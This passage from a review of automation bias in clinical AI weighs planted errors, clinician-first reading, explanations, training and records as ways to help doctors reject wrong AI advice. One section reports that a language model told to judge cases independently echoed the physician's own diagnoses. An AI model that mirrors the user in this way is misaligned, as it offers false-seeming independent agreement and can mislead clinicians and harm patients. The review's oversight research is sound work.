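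These results are in tension with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey co-wrote, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments reduced errors without eliminating them, so the two are compatible if "prevent" means stopping the bias altogether. The researchers also tested only students, within hours of the failure, and nobody knows whether the benefit would last through months of clinical work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later, which is a reason to include failures from the start.

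For clinicians, this kind of training is mostly at the proposal stage. Hodder (2025), a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, suggests that hospitals collect their AI's misreadings into teaching libraries and ask residents to explain whether they agree with each one. Lee and colleagues have released a web tool that provides both reliable and error-prone AI assistance on newborn X-rays, to "inoculate" clinicians against automated errors. Neither source presents evidence that clinicians catch more errors after such training.

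### Sustaining attention during use

If a mammogram reader's software leaves one cancer unmarked in every 1,667 examinations, and the hospital planted one more unmarked cancer in every 100, she would see one about every 94 examinations. It is uncertain whether that is often enough to keep her searching carefully.

In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists saw planted cancers at a similar rate, roughly one in 140 examinations, and still missed 30% of them. This suggests that adding a few cancers does little by itself. But the radiologists got no immediate feedback on the cancers they missed, so the experiment does not show what effect planted cancers would have with that feedback.

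Chen and Howe review experiments that did give feedback, in short bursts of images with frequent targets. In one of them, people searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage for weapons that appeared in only 2%. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which held a weapon, and told participants after each of these images whether they were right. Participants missed weapons no more often in the images where weapons were rare than in the blocks, but they raised more false alarms. Two later studies found that bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless images. One tested airport screeners, and the other tested cytologists, who examine cervical cells for signs of cancer. The cytology study is the closest to a clinical test, but it involved no AI.

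The benefit of a burst wears off over a few dozen images. If a single planted error kept a mammogram reader alert for 30 examinations, errors planted at random once per 100 examinations would keep her alert for only about 26% of them. Raising that to nearly 80% would take one planted error in every 20 examinations. Repeated bursts would also take a lot of time, since reading 40 mammograms takes about 40 minutes.

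The Berlin students stayed more careful for two hours after one failure, so planted errors might work in two ways. Seeing more cancers makes a reader expect cancer more often, but that expectation fades quickly when the cancers stop. Seeing the software miss a cancer teaches her that it can fail, which she may remember for longer. If the second effect matters more, a hospital could use few planted errors, but each would have to look like a real failure of the AI.

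The type of planted error probably matters too. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people searching for tools found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. Seeing water bottles frequently did not help people find rare guns. Planted cancers should therefore resemble the ones the software tends to miss.

A direct test would randomise clinicians to routine work with or without planted AI errors and compare how many of the AI's real errors they catch. Until someone runs one, using planted errors to sustain attention in hospitals is only a proposal. Lee and colleagues' experiment can't replace this test, because its corrupted AI was wrong far more often than an AI would seem to be under any such scheme.

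### Measuring the catch rate

Measurement is the most developed of the three uses. Evans and colleagues have shown that a hospital can measure radiologists' miss rate by planting cases in their ordinary work, and they suggest adapting the method for routine audit. Measuring the catch rate would also require hiding the AI's mark.

The main difficulty is numbers. If *p* is the true catch rate and *n* the number of plants, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

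margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a reader's true catch rate is 70%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 planted errors. A reader with 5,000 examinations a year and one planted error per 100 would see 50 in a year, which gives a margin of about 13 points. If she catches 35 of the 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Real errors would accumulate far more slowly. At three missed cancers a year, she would need 27 years to reach 81, and the hospital would have to find out about every one.

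| What the hospital wants to know about one reader | Plants needed | Time at 50 plants a year |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate to within 10 points | 81 | About 1.6 years |
| Catch rate to within 5 points | 323 | About 6.5 years |
| Whether it has fallen from 70% to 50% (80% chance of detecting the fall) | About 90 before and 90 after | Nearly 4 years |

A department can learn about its readers as a group much sooner. Ten readers would together see 500 planted errors in a year, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if every planted error is in a different case. If all ten read the same 50 mammograms, the margin is wider, because an unusually hard set would lower everyone's score.

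Comparing individual readers takes more plants than estimating a department average. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of TIP scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 plants per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which required between 159 and 324 plants, depending on the period. If radiologists differed from one another about as much as the screeners did, 50 plants would give a reliability of only about 0.5. A hospital that sent its lowest scorers for retraining after one year would often choose the wrong people.

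The margin of error accounts only for chance. Planted cancers may be easier to see than the ones the AI really misses, in which case the catch rate would overstate how many real misses clinicians catch. This happened at the airport, where screeners found a larger share of the planted weapons than of the items that auditors smuggled in. The most realistic plants would be cancers that the hospital's own software missed, and the hospital would not have to falsify the software's output to use them. But there would be few of them (six per 10,000 women in the earlier example), and an updated version of the software might mark them.

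A hospital also needs normal cases as controls, because without them a radiologist who recalled every woman would appear to catch every error. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment judged 20% of their normal cases abnormal. Archived cancers with the AI's correct marks left in place would show how often a radiologist wrongly dismisses a mark.

### Patients, consent and workload

Planting a false output on a current patient's scan is safe only if the system always corrects it before the radiologist signs the report. If the system crashed after displaying the false output, the radiologist could sign a report based on it. The system should therefore block signing until it displays the real output. Archived cases avoid this danger, although a fictitious patient's record could still cause confusion if it got mixed in with real ones.

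Buser and colleagues warn of a subtler risk in airport screening, where screeners who encounter only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no plant. Similarly, a radiologist who reports a suspicious area and gets no response from the system has learned only that the case was not planted. Airports still run covert tests with real objects partly for this reason, but hospitals have no obvious equivalent.

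Planted errors also involve deceiving clinicians. The usual answer is to tell them that plants exist but not which cases they are. TIP works this way, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave written consent under a protocol that an ethics board had approved. Chen and Howe told their participants about the plants because they thought a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. Knowing that plants exist does not seem to give them away, since none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising one. Patient consent is a harder problem. A patient whose scan carries a false AI output bears a small risk for the benefit of others, and has a stronger claim to be asked for consent than someone whose anonymised mammogram comes from an archive.

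Reading 50 archived mammograms at about a minute each would take a reader less than an hour a year, plus the time she spends on the feedback. Preparing them is more work, and Evans and colleagues found it challenging to do by hand. The largest burden could arise if the plants succeed in making readers more careful. Five more seconds on each of a reader's 5,000 examinations would add about seven hours a year, plus any extra recalls of healthy women.

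### Recognisable plants and lost trust

Clinicians who can spot a plant may learn to look for plants instead of disease. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), airport screeners rated 600 TIP images, and 34% of the images either contained visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 screeners for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025) and found that weapons lying at odd angles to the rest of the bag were easier to detect. Removing that flaw would lower the overall hit rate by only about one percentage point, whereas leaving out plants in simple, uncluttered bags lowered it by about ten points. Easy plants therefore distort the measured hit rate more than artificial-looking ones.

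Airports can plant complete, pre-checked images only where screeners never see the bag itself. Radiology has an advantage here because many radiologists never meet the patient. Over years of use, however, other clues could reveal which cases were planted. Only 46% of the inserted mammograms came with earlier ones for comparison, so a radiologist might come to suspect cases without them. Radiologists would also begin to recognise repeated cases, so the hospital would need a steady supply of new ones.

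Planted errors could also make clinicians distrust a good AI. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust in the aid fell sharply after one early failure, recovered slowly, and never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. If radiologists lost trust in this way and started dismissing correct marks, any gain in the catch rate could soon disappear. The Berlin results are somewhat reassuring, because students who had seen the aid miss faults did not become more suspicious of its diagnoses. If radiologists respond the same way, planting missed cancers would make them search unmarked mammograms harder without discounting the AI's marks.

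Telling the radiologist that the hospital planted the error should further protect her trust in the software, since the software did not fail. It may also weaken the lesson for the same reason. The Berlin students had no such explanation, so as far as they knew, the aid had made a real error.

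## Does it help to withhold the AI's answer until the clinician has judged?

In staged disclosure, the radiologist first reads the mammogram with the software's marks hidden and records whether she would recall the woman. She then sees the marks and makes a final decision. With planted errors, by contrast, she sees the AI's output while she forms her view.

The AI's answer cannot influence a judgement that the clinician recorded before seeing it. If she noted a suspicious area and the software marked nothing, the disagreement is on record, and she has to decide deliberately whether to drop her finding. Her first judgements also let the hospital track how well she performs without the AI.

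Withholding the AI's answer protects only the clinician's first judgement. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study and the physicians in Chanda's all answered before they saw the AI's output, yet wrong advice still changed some of their correct judgements. Withholding the answer helps only if clinicians respond to a disagreement by looking at the case again, and are then good at telling whether they or the AI is right.

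### Ways to stage the answer

The fullest version of withholding is the older "second reader" use of computer-aided detection, in which the clinician first records their unaided findings and the system then shows everything the AI found. Many approved products still work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*.

Alternatively, the AI's output can stay hidden until the clinician asks for it. This saves time on cases she finds easy, but if she is confidently wrong, she has no reason to ask. Unless the system requires her to record a judgement first, she can also ask as soon as she opens the images, which amounts to concurrent reading.

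A third option is to show the AI's output only when it conflicts with the clinician's judgment. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes software that compares the radiologist's report with the AI's findings and alerts her only to a discrepancy or a missed finding. A hospital could limit the alerts to findings she left out, so that they would never prompt her to drop a cancer she had seen and the AI had missed. But if she files a normal report and no alert appears, she learns that the AI found nothing either, which may make her more confident in her report even when both have missed a cancer.

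The system could also release its output in steps, showing the location of a suspicious spot, then a risk score, then a proposed diagnosis. The clinician would record her view of each step before seeing the next. This would let her interpret the spot for herself, but it would not help her find a cancer the software had not marked, because the first step shows where the software found something and where it did not. The main trials of clinician-first reading revealed the AI's whole output at once, so they do not show whether the extra steps are worth the time.

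### Cognitive forcing

Medicine used similar methods, called cognitive forcing functions, before diagnostic AI. They interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such interruptions make people less likely to accept wrong AI advice.

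The 199 participants were members of the public recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only on request, after giving their own answer, or after a 30-second wait.

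When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its advice picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those in the three forcing designs and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

Over all the questions, however, forcing made no real difference (57% correct, against 56% with immediate advice). Participants caught more of the AI's errors but made less use of its good advice. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

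The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a simple delay. When the AI's advice was wrong, participants tended to do better with the systems they trusted less and were less keen to use again, which suggests that hospitals should expect complaints.

### When radiologists go first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of when specialists see the AI's output, on a task close to their normal work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

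The table gives the results for the findings on which experts were least likely to disagree, where it is clearest who was right.

| | Catch rate (AI wrong) | False override rate (AI right) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's output visible from the start | 62% | 4% |
| Radiologist judges first | 66% | 6% |

The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer followed it less, so they caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially since the two groups were made up of different people.

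If the differences are real, judging first was worse on balance with this AI, which was right on 94% of findings across the whole set. In 1,000 findings at that accuracy, radiologists who judged first would catch two or three more of the 60 AI errors than those who saw the AI's answer first, but they would also wrongly reject about 19 more of the 940 correct answers.

### Clinging to the first answer

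The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of 10,560 findings. Those 70 were about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed.

The radiologists would often have done better to switch to the AI's answer. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%, and they disagreed on 11%. Because each finding was a yes-or-no question, one side was right in every disagreement, so these figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements. Some of the radiologists' "errors" are debatable, though, because the correct answer was defined as the majority opinion of 10 to 13 experts, and the researchers favoured images on which experts disagreed.

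Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, like returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision because they have invested in it and tend to look for evidence that supports it. Some of the radiologists may also have thought the AI was poor. Those who judged first rated the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its answer from the start.

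A visible disagreement also did little to make radiologists seek help. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had judged first. These rates are imprecise because some participants never asked for a second opinion. Still, a hospital that adopts staging cannot assume that clinicians will investigate the disagreements it reveals.

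### Trials with language models

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomised 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's assessment of written cases either before or after giving their own. Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85% on average. The others averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards.

The three-point gap could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. The AI-first group did better by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

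This is weak evidence against staging as a safeguard. The model scored nearly 90% alone, so any arrangement that led physicians to follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Staging should help when the model is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not report separate results for those cases. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the model's assessment improved the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

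A smaller experiment found the opposite of the veterinary result. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone and then again after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

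PULSE's leading diagnosis was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. From the outcomes that Huang and colleagues report, it is possible to work out how each clinician did on both sets:

| | AI errors caught, per clinician | Correct AI answers rejected, per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| AI's output visible from the start | 3 to 14 of 35 | 6 to 20 of 47 |
| Clinician judges first | 0 to 3 of 35 | 4 to 10 of 47 |

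Here the clinicians who judged first followed the AI more. They rejected fewer of its correct answers and caught almost none of its errors.

These clinicians were not randomised, and only one group included residents, so the order of judgement may not be the cause. Confidence could also explain the contrast with the veterinary study. The junior specialists who worked alone got about 35% of the cases right, so they had good reason to doubt themselves when PULSE disagreed, whereas the veterinary radiologists were right on about 90% of findings. Committing to an answer may make clinicians less willing to change it mainly if they are confident. If so, withholding the AI's answer at first would be least likely to protect trainees, who accepted wrong advice most readily in several experiments.

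### An AI that copies the clinician

Another risk of having the clinician answer first is that a language model may adapt its answer to the clinician's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen the physician's answer.

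If the AI's answer is influenced by the physician's reasoning, a physician who is wrong may receive what looks like independent agreement. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models with varied samples of clinical reasoning and reports that this influence can make the advice better or worse.

The system can easily keep the clinician's judgement from influencing the AI's initial assessment by generating and storing that assessment before it receives hers, then hiding it until she has answered. The AI could still drift towards her view in a later conversation, but the stored assessment would remain as a comparison.

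### Second reading and its costs

Radiology researchers have compared second-reader and concurrent use of detection software for years. *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reported a randomised crossover trial in which 36 ultrasound specialists read 709 images and videos of fetal brains. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) reported results from 16 experienced radiologists who used an older kind of software to look for polyps on CT scans of the bowel.

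| | Unaided | Concurrent | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal brain ultrasound: accuracy (Lin and colleagues) | 73% | 80% | 82% |
| Fetal brain ultrasound: median reading time | 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| CT of the bowel: sensitivity (Boone and colleagues) | 57.5% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| CT of the bowel: specificity | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a systematic review, also reports that second reading has an advantage of about two percentage points in sensitivity for lung nodules. The advantage is small but similar across three tasks.

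However, a second reader looks at the images twice, and might find more lesions because of the extra time alone rather than independent judgement. These figures are also averages over all cases, so they do not show whether readers caught more of the software's errors.

Second reading took the ultrasound specialists about 50% longer than concurrent reading, and Lin and colleagues recommend concurrent use as more efficient. Other estimates are less certain. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of lung nodule studies, found that second-reader software added 78 seconds per scan compared with unaided reading, but the confidence interval ran from 58 seconds saved to 213 added. Answering before GPT-4 added about a minute to the ten and a half minutes physicians took per case. The veterinary radiologists took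 no longer when they went first, but their speeds varied so widely that the study could have missed a moderate slowdown.

The larger drawback may be losing the time that AI would otherwise save. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, radiologists took 179 seconds per brain scan without AI and 136 seconds with its marks visible. If they had to read each scan unaided first, they would lose those 43 seconds and then need more time to review the marks. In the pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, however, radiologists took longer to read chest X-rays when the software's marks were on the screen, so withholding the marks at first would lose less time there.

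When AI drafts reports or replies to patients, having the clinician write a full first attempt would defeat the purpose. A quicker compromise would be to ask the clinician for only the most important judgement before showing the draft. A physician who had to record how urgent a message was before reading a fluent reply about a stomach bug might have recognised the child's diabetic ketoacidosis.

Programmes that already use two readers can avoid making anyone read the same case twice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that if AI replaced one of the two radiologists and arbitration continued, human readings before arbitration would fall by 46% and arbitration readings would rise by 60%. Total reader time would still fall by 32%, in a calculation that appears to count each arbitration as five ordinary readings.

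The first radiologist's judgement stays independent if she cannot see the AI's result. A different person settles any disagreement between her and the AI, and that person has no earlier answer to defend. The arbitrator can still defer to a wrong AI result, and findings that both the radiologist and the AI miss remain a weakness, as in the supporting-reader design.

### Token first reads

If a radiologist knows the AI's marks will appear as soon as she enters an answer, she may glance at the images and click "normal". The hospital's records would show an independent judgement she never really made. This could be worse than showing her the marks from the start, because she may feel committed to an answer she barely considered.

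The ultrasound trial is reassuring on this point because the specialists' first answers in second-reader mode were about as accurate as their answers when they had no AI at all. But they were taking part in a study and judging one image or clip at a time. A radiologist who has a long list of examinations and has spent months using software that usually agrees with her has more reason to hurry.

### Live procedures and urgent scans

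Withholding the AI's answer is impractical when the clinician has to act on what she sees while it is still in view. In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist would have to examine a stretch of bowel without the boxes the AI draws around polyps, then go back and inspect it again with them. That would lengthen the procedure, and she might not find the same polyp the second time.

Delaying the detection box by a second or two would give the endoscopist a chance to spot the polyp herself, but she might move past it in that time. Withholding the AI's answer is more practical once she has found a polyp and is holding the camera still. She can then say whether it looks precancerous before the software displays its classification.

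Withholding the AI's answer is harder with triage software, because moving a scan to the top of the list reveals that the scan was flagged as possibly urgent, even if the system hides the marks. Turning off the reordering would restore the radiologist's independence but make the patient wait longer. In the pulmonary embolism study, alerts usually came after radiologists had opened the scan, but they did not have to record a view first, so nobody can tell whether an alert changed their minds.

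## Do explanations, training and accountability help clinicians reject wrong advice?

A hospital that cannot withhold the AI's answer can still try to change how clinicians respond to it, by showing them why the AI gave that answer, teaching them how the AI fails, or changing the consequences of disagreeing with it. These measures help only if they make clinicians better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more or less willing to accept the AI's advice in general.

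### Heat maps

In medical imaging, the explanation is often a heat map, a coloured overlay that shows which parts of an image most influenced the AI's output. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested image explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, these clinicians viewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

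In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), 73.0% of clinicians' diagnoses were right without AI. Accuracy fell to 61.7% with a systematically biased AI, and to 63.9% when its predictions came with explanations. That difference of about 2 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance. With an ordinary AI, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

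A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan was much more favourable to heat maps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly shifted the AI's suggested category by one step on 30% of the mammograms. When the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, they followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

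In the other half of the readings, the radiologists recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion. They then abandoned a correct judgement for the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of readings without heat maps and 17.2% with them, so judging first seems to have given them little protection against wrong advice.

The order of the sessions could explain some of the improvement. The radiologists always used heat maps last, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and may have been surer of their own views. The effect was also smaller after statistical adjustment. In the raw counts, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 62% lower with heat maps, compared with 44% lower in the researchers' adjusted model.

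The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heat maps seem more helpful than they would be with real AI errors. The researchers changed the AI's category, and if they left the heat map alone, it still reflected the AI's original analysis. A radiologist might then have noticed that a weak highlight did not fit an alarming category. When a real AI is wrong, the same faulty analysis produces both the category and the heat map, so such a mismatch is less likely.

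In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning 92 radiologists to separate groups. Some saw only the AI's suggestion, some could also open a heat map, and some could open both a heat map and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. The radiologists categorized each breast on 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. They were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. The groups' errors did not differ significantly.

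The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases that had one, but looked at the charts for more than two seconds in only 9%. With about 13 radiologists per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a halving of the errors caused by wrong suggestions, which is roughly what the Milan study found.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The heat map was again shown last, but the 0.8-point gain from adding it was not statistically significant.

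### When an explanation can be checked

An explanation helps a clinician reject a wrong answer only if it makes checking the answer easier than doing the task herself. A box around a suspected polyp does this, because the endoscopist can inspect one spot instead of the whole bowel wall. A heat map over the lower part of a lung usually doesn't, because pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud that area and the clinician still has to do the original task of telling them apart.

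The condition suggests which explanations are worth building. For example, software that estimates the percentage of tumour cells in a sample could outline every cell it counted as tumour. A pathologist could check a few dozen outlines faster than she could count the cells, and would see at once if the software had mistaken inflamed tissue for cancer.

Explanations help least when the software fails to mark a cancer, which is the kind of error that hurt the NHS readers' performance. A radiologist can check an unmarked image only by searching all of it, as she would without the software.

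Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still have a lot to do to develop better explanation tools. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) instead argues from her experiment and others that ways of verifying an AI's output make its use safe more reliably than explanations do. An explanation that is easy to check fits both proposals, but when an explanation is hard to check, making it clearer may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

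### Explanations in words

People tend to find a language model's arguments for its answer persuasive whether or not the answer is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported that written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. If the AI were right 80% of the time, these changes would add about three percentage points to the share of cases in which people correctly followed or overrode it, even though they had become no better at spotting errors.

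Source links had a similar effect on the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 77% of the time if they saw support for it in the sources, and 34% if they didn't. But apparent support also made physicians much more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Physicians can quickly confirm that a source contains a statement, but deciding whether the statement settles this patient's diagnosis takes the same expertise as making the diagnosis.

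Step-by-step reasoning looked more promising in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning group was the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group that saw a single diagnosis.

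Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if it came with reasoning. If they saw a single diagnosis, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief text around it was sound. Asking GPT-4 to reason also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so some of the reasoning group's advantage came from better advice. Reasoning had no significant benefit when the researchers kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, although a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured it.

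The ranked list was clearly worse for oversight. Radiologists followed its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete list, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. However, the list was wrong on seven of the 20 cases and the reasoning on four, and the list's errors may have been harder to recognise.

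Physicians may resist a persuasive explanation better than the public does. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among lay participants. Experienced physicians were less swayed by wrong advice.

### Training and warnings

Teaching clinicians that AI makes mistakes has had little measurable effect on how they handle particular mistakes. Flawed advice still misled physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists a video about AI's pitfalls, its strengths, or both, and showed a fourth group no video. The four groups' errors did not differ significantly.

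*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested a tutorial on lung nodule detection software with 20 radiologists in the Netherlands. The tutorial used three CT scans to show obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules the software had missed. Half of the radiologists also answered questions about the software and received feedback. Both versions improved understanding of the software, but the two groups changed their assessments about equally often after seeing its output. Every radiologist had a tutorial, so the study cannot show whether training is better than none.

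A clinician who knows that an AI is wrong 10% of the time still doesn't know which cases it gets wrong. In any one case, the best use of that fact is to follow the AI unless she has strong evidence against it, which she was probably doing already. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct answers, she needs information about the case in front of her. Without that, she can at least learn what kind of failure to look for, as the engineering students in Berlin did in practice.

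*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested case-by-case warnings in a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models of different families. Those who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain on the flawed recommendations would be about 15 points if the physicians did no better on the sound ones.

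The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light only in combination. The light probably accounted for most of the effect, since the benchmark figure was the same for every case. In effect, three more AI systems checked the first one, and the physicians acted on the results. This should work well for errors that researchers insert, because the other models are unlikely to make the same ones. But when ChatGPT makes its own error, models trained on similar text may make it too, and a green light would then reassure the physician about a wrong answer.

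### What stays on file

Thomas Dratsch, who led the sham-AI mammography experiment, suggested that clinicians would be less prone to automation bias if they felt accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. Accountability can also make clinicians more likely to defer to the AI, if they expect more blame for a mistake when the AI's contrary answer is on record.

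*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a record matters. Six radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan. They read the set four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed was a different AI product each time. A researcher had actually chosen the outputs, which were the same all three times. They were wrong on 12 X-rays, labelling four with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal".

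In one session the radiologists were told the hospital would keep the AI's results on file, and in another that it would delete them. In the last session they were again told the results would be kept, and a box marked the suspicious region on every X-ray labelled "abnormal". The researchers left out one radiologist, who had doubted the cover story and had not noticed the instructions about records. The table gives the error rates of the other five on the 12 X-rays with wrong labels.

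| | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Changing how the AI's labels were presented undid only a small part of the harm that the wrong labels did. The radiologists knew the AI was imperfect, because the researchers had told them its minimum accuracy before each session, but they still missed many more cancers than they had when working alone.

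There is little evidence on deletion. Five radiologists each read four cancers, giving 20 readings, so the rates for missed cancers with AI correspond to about seven, five and four misses. The difference in misses between keeping and deleting could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13). The difference in false alarms was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but it amounts to about two readings in 40.

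The fall in missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% is also hard to attribute to the box, because the box appeared only on X-rays labelled "abnormal" and none of those four cancers had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on the "abnormal" X-rays and left them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same four cancers for the fourth time, which could explain the improvement just as well.

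A record kept in real practice might influence clinicians more, since nobody in the experiment could be sued. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images, and cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But if a hospital deleted the AI's output, it could no longer find out how often its clinicians catch the AI's errors.

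### How jurors judge a missed finding

A 2025 experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that radiologists have reason to worry. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about one sued for missing a cancer. The information they received about the AI varied, and they judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist.

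| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

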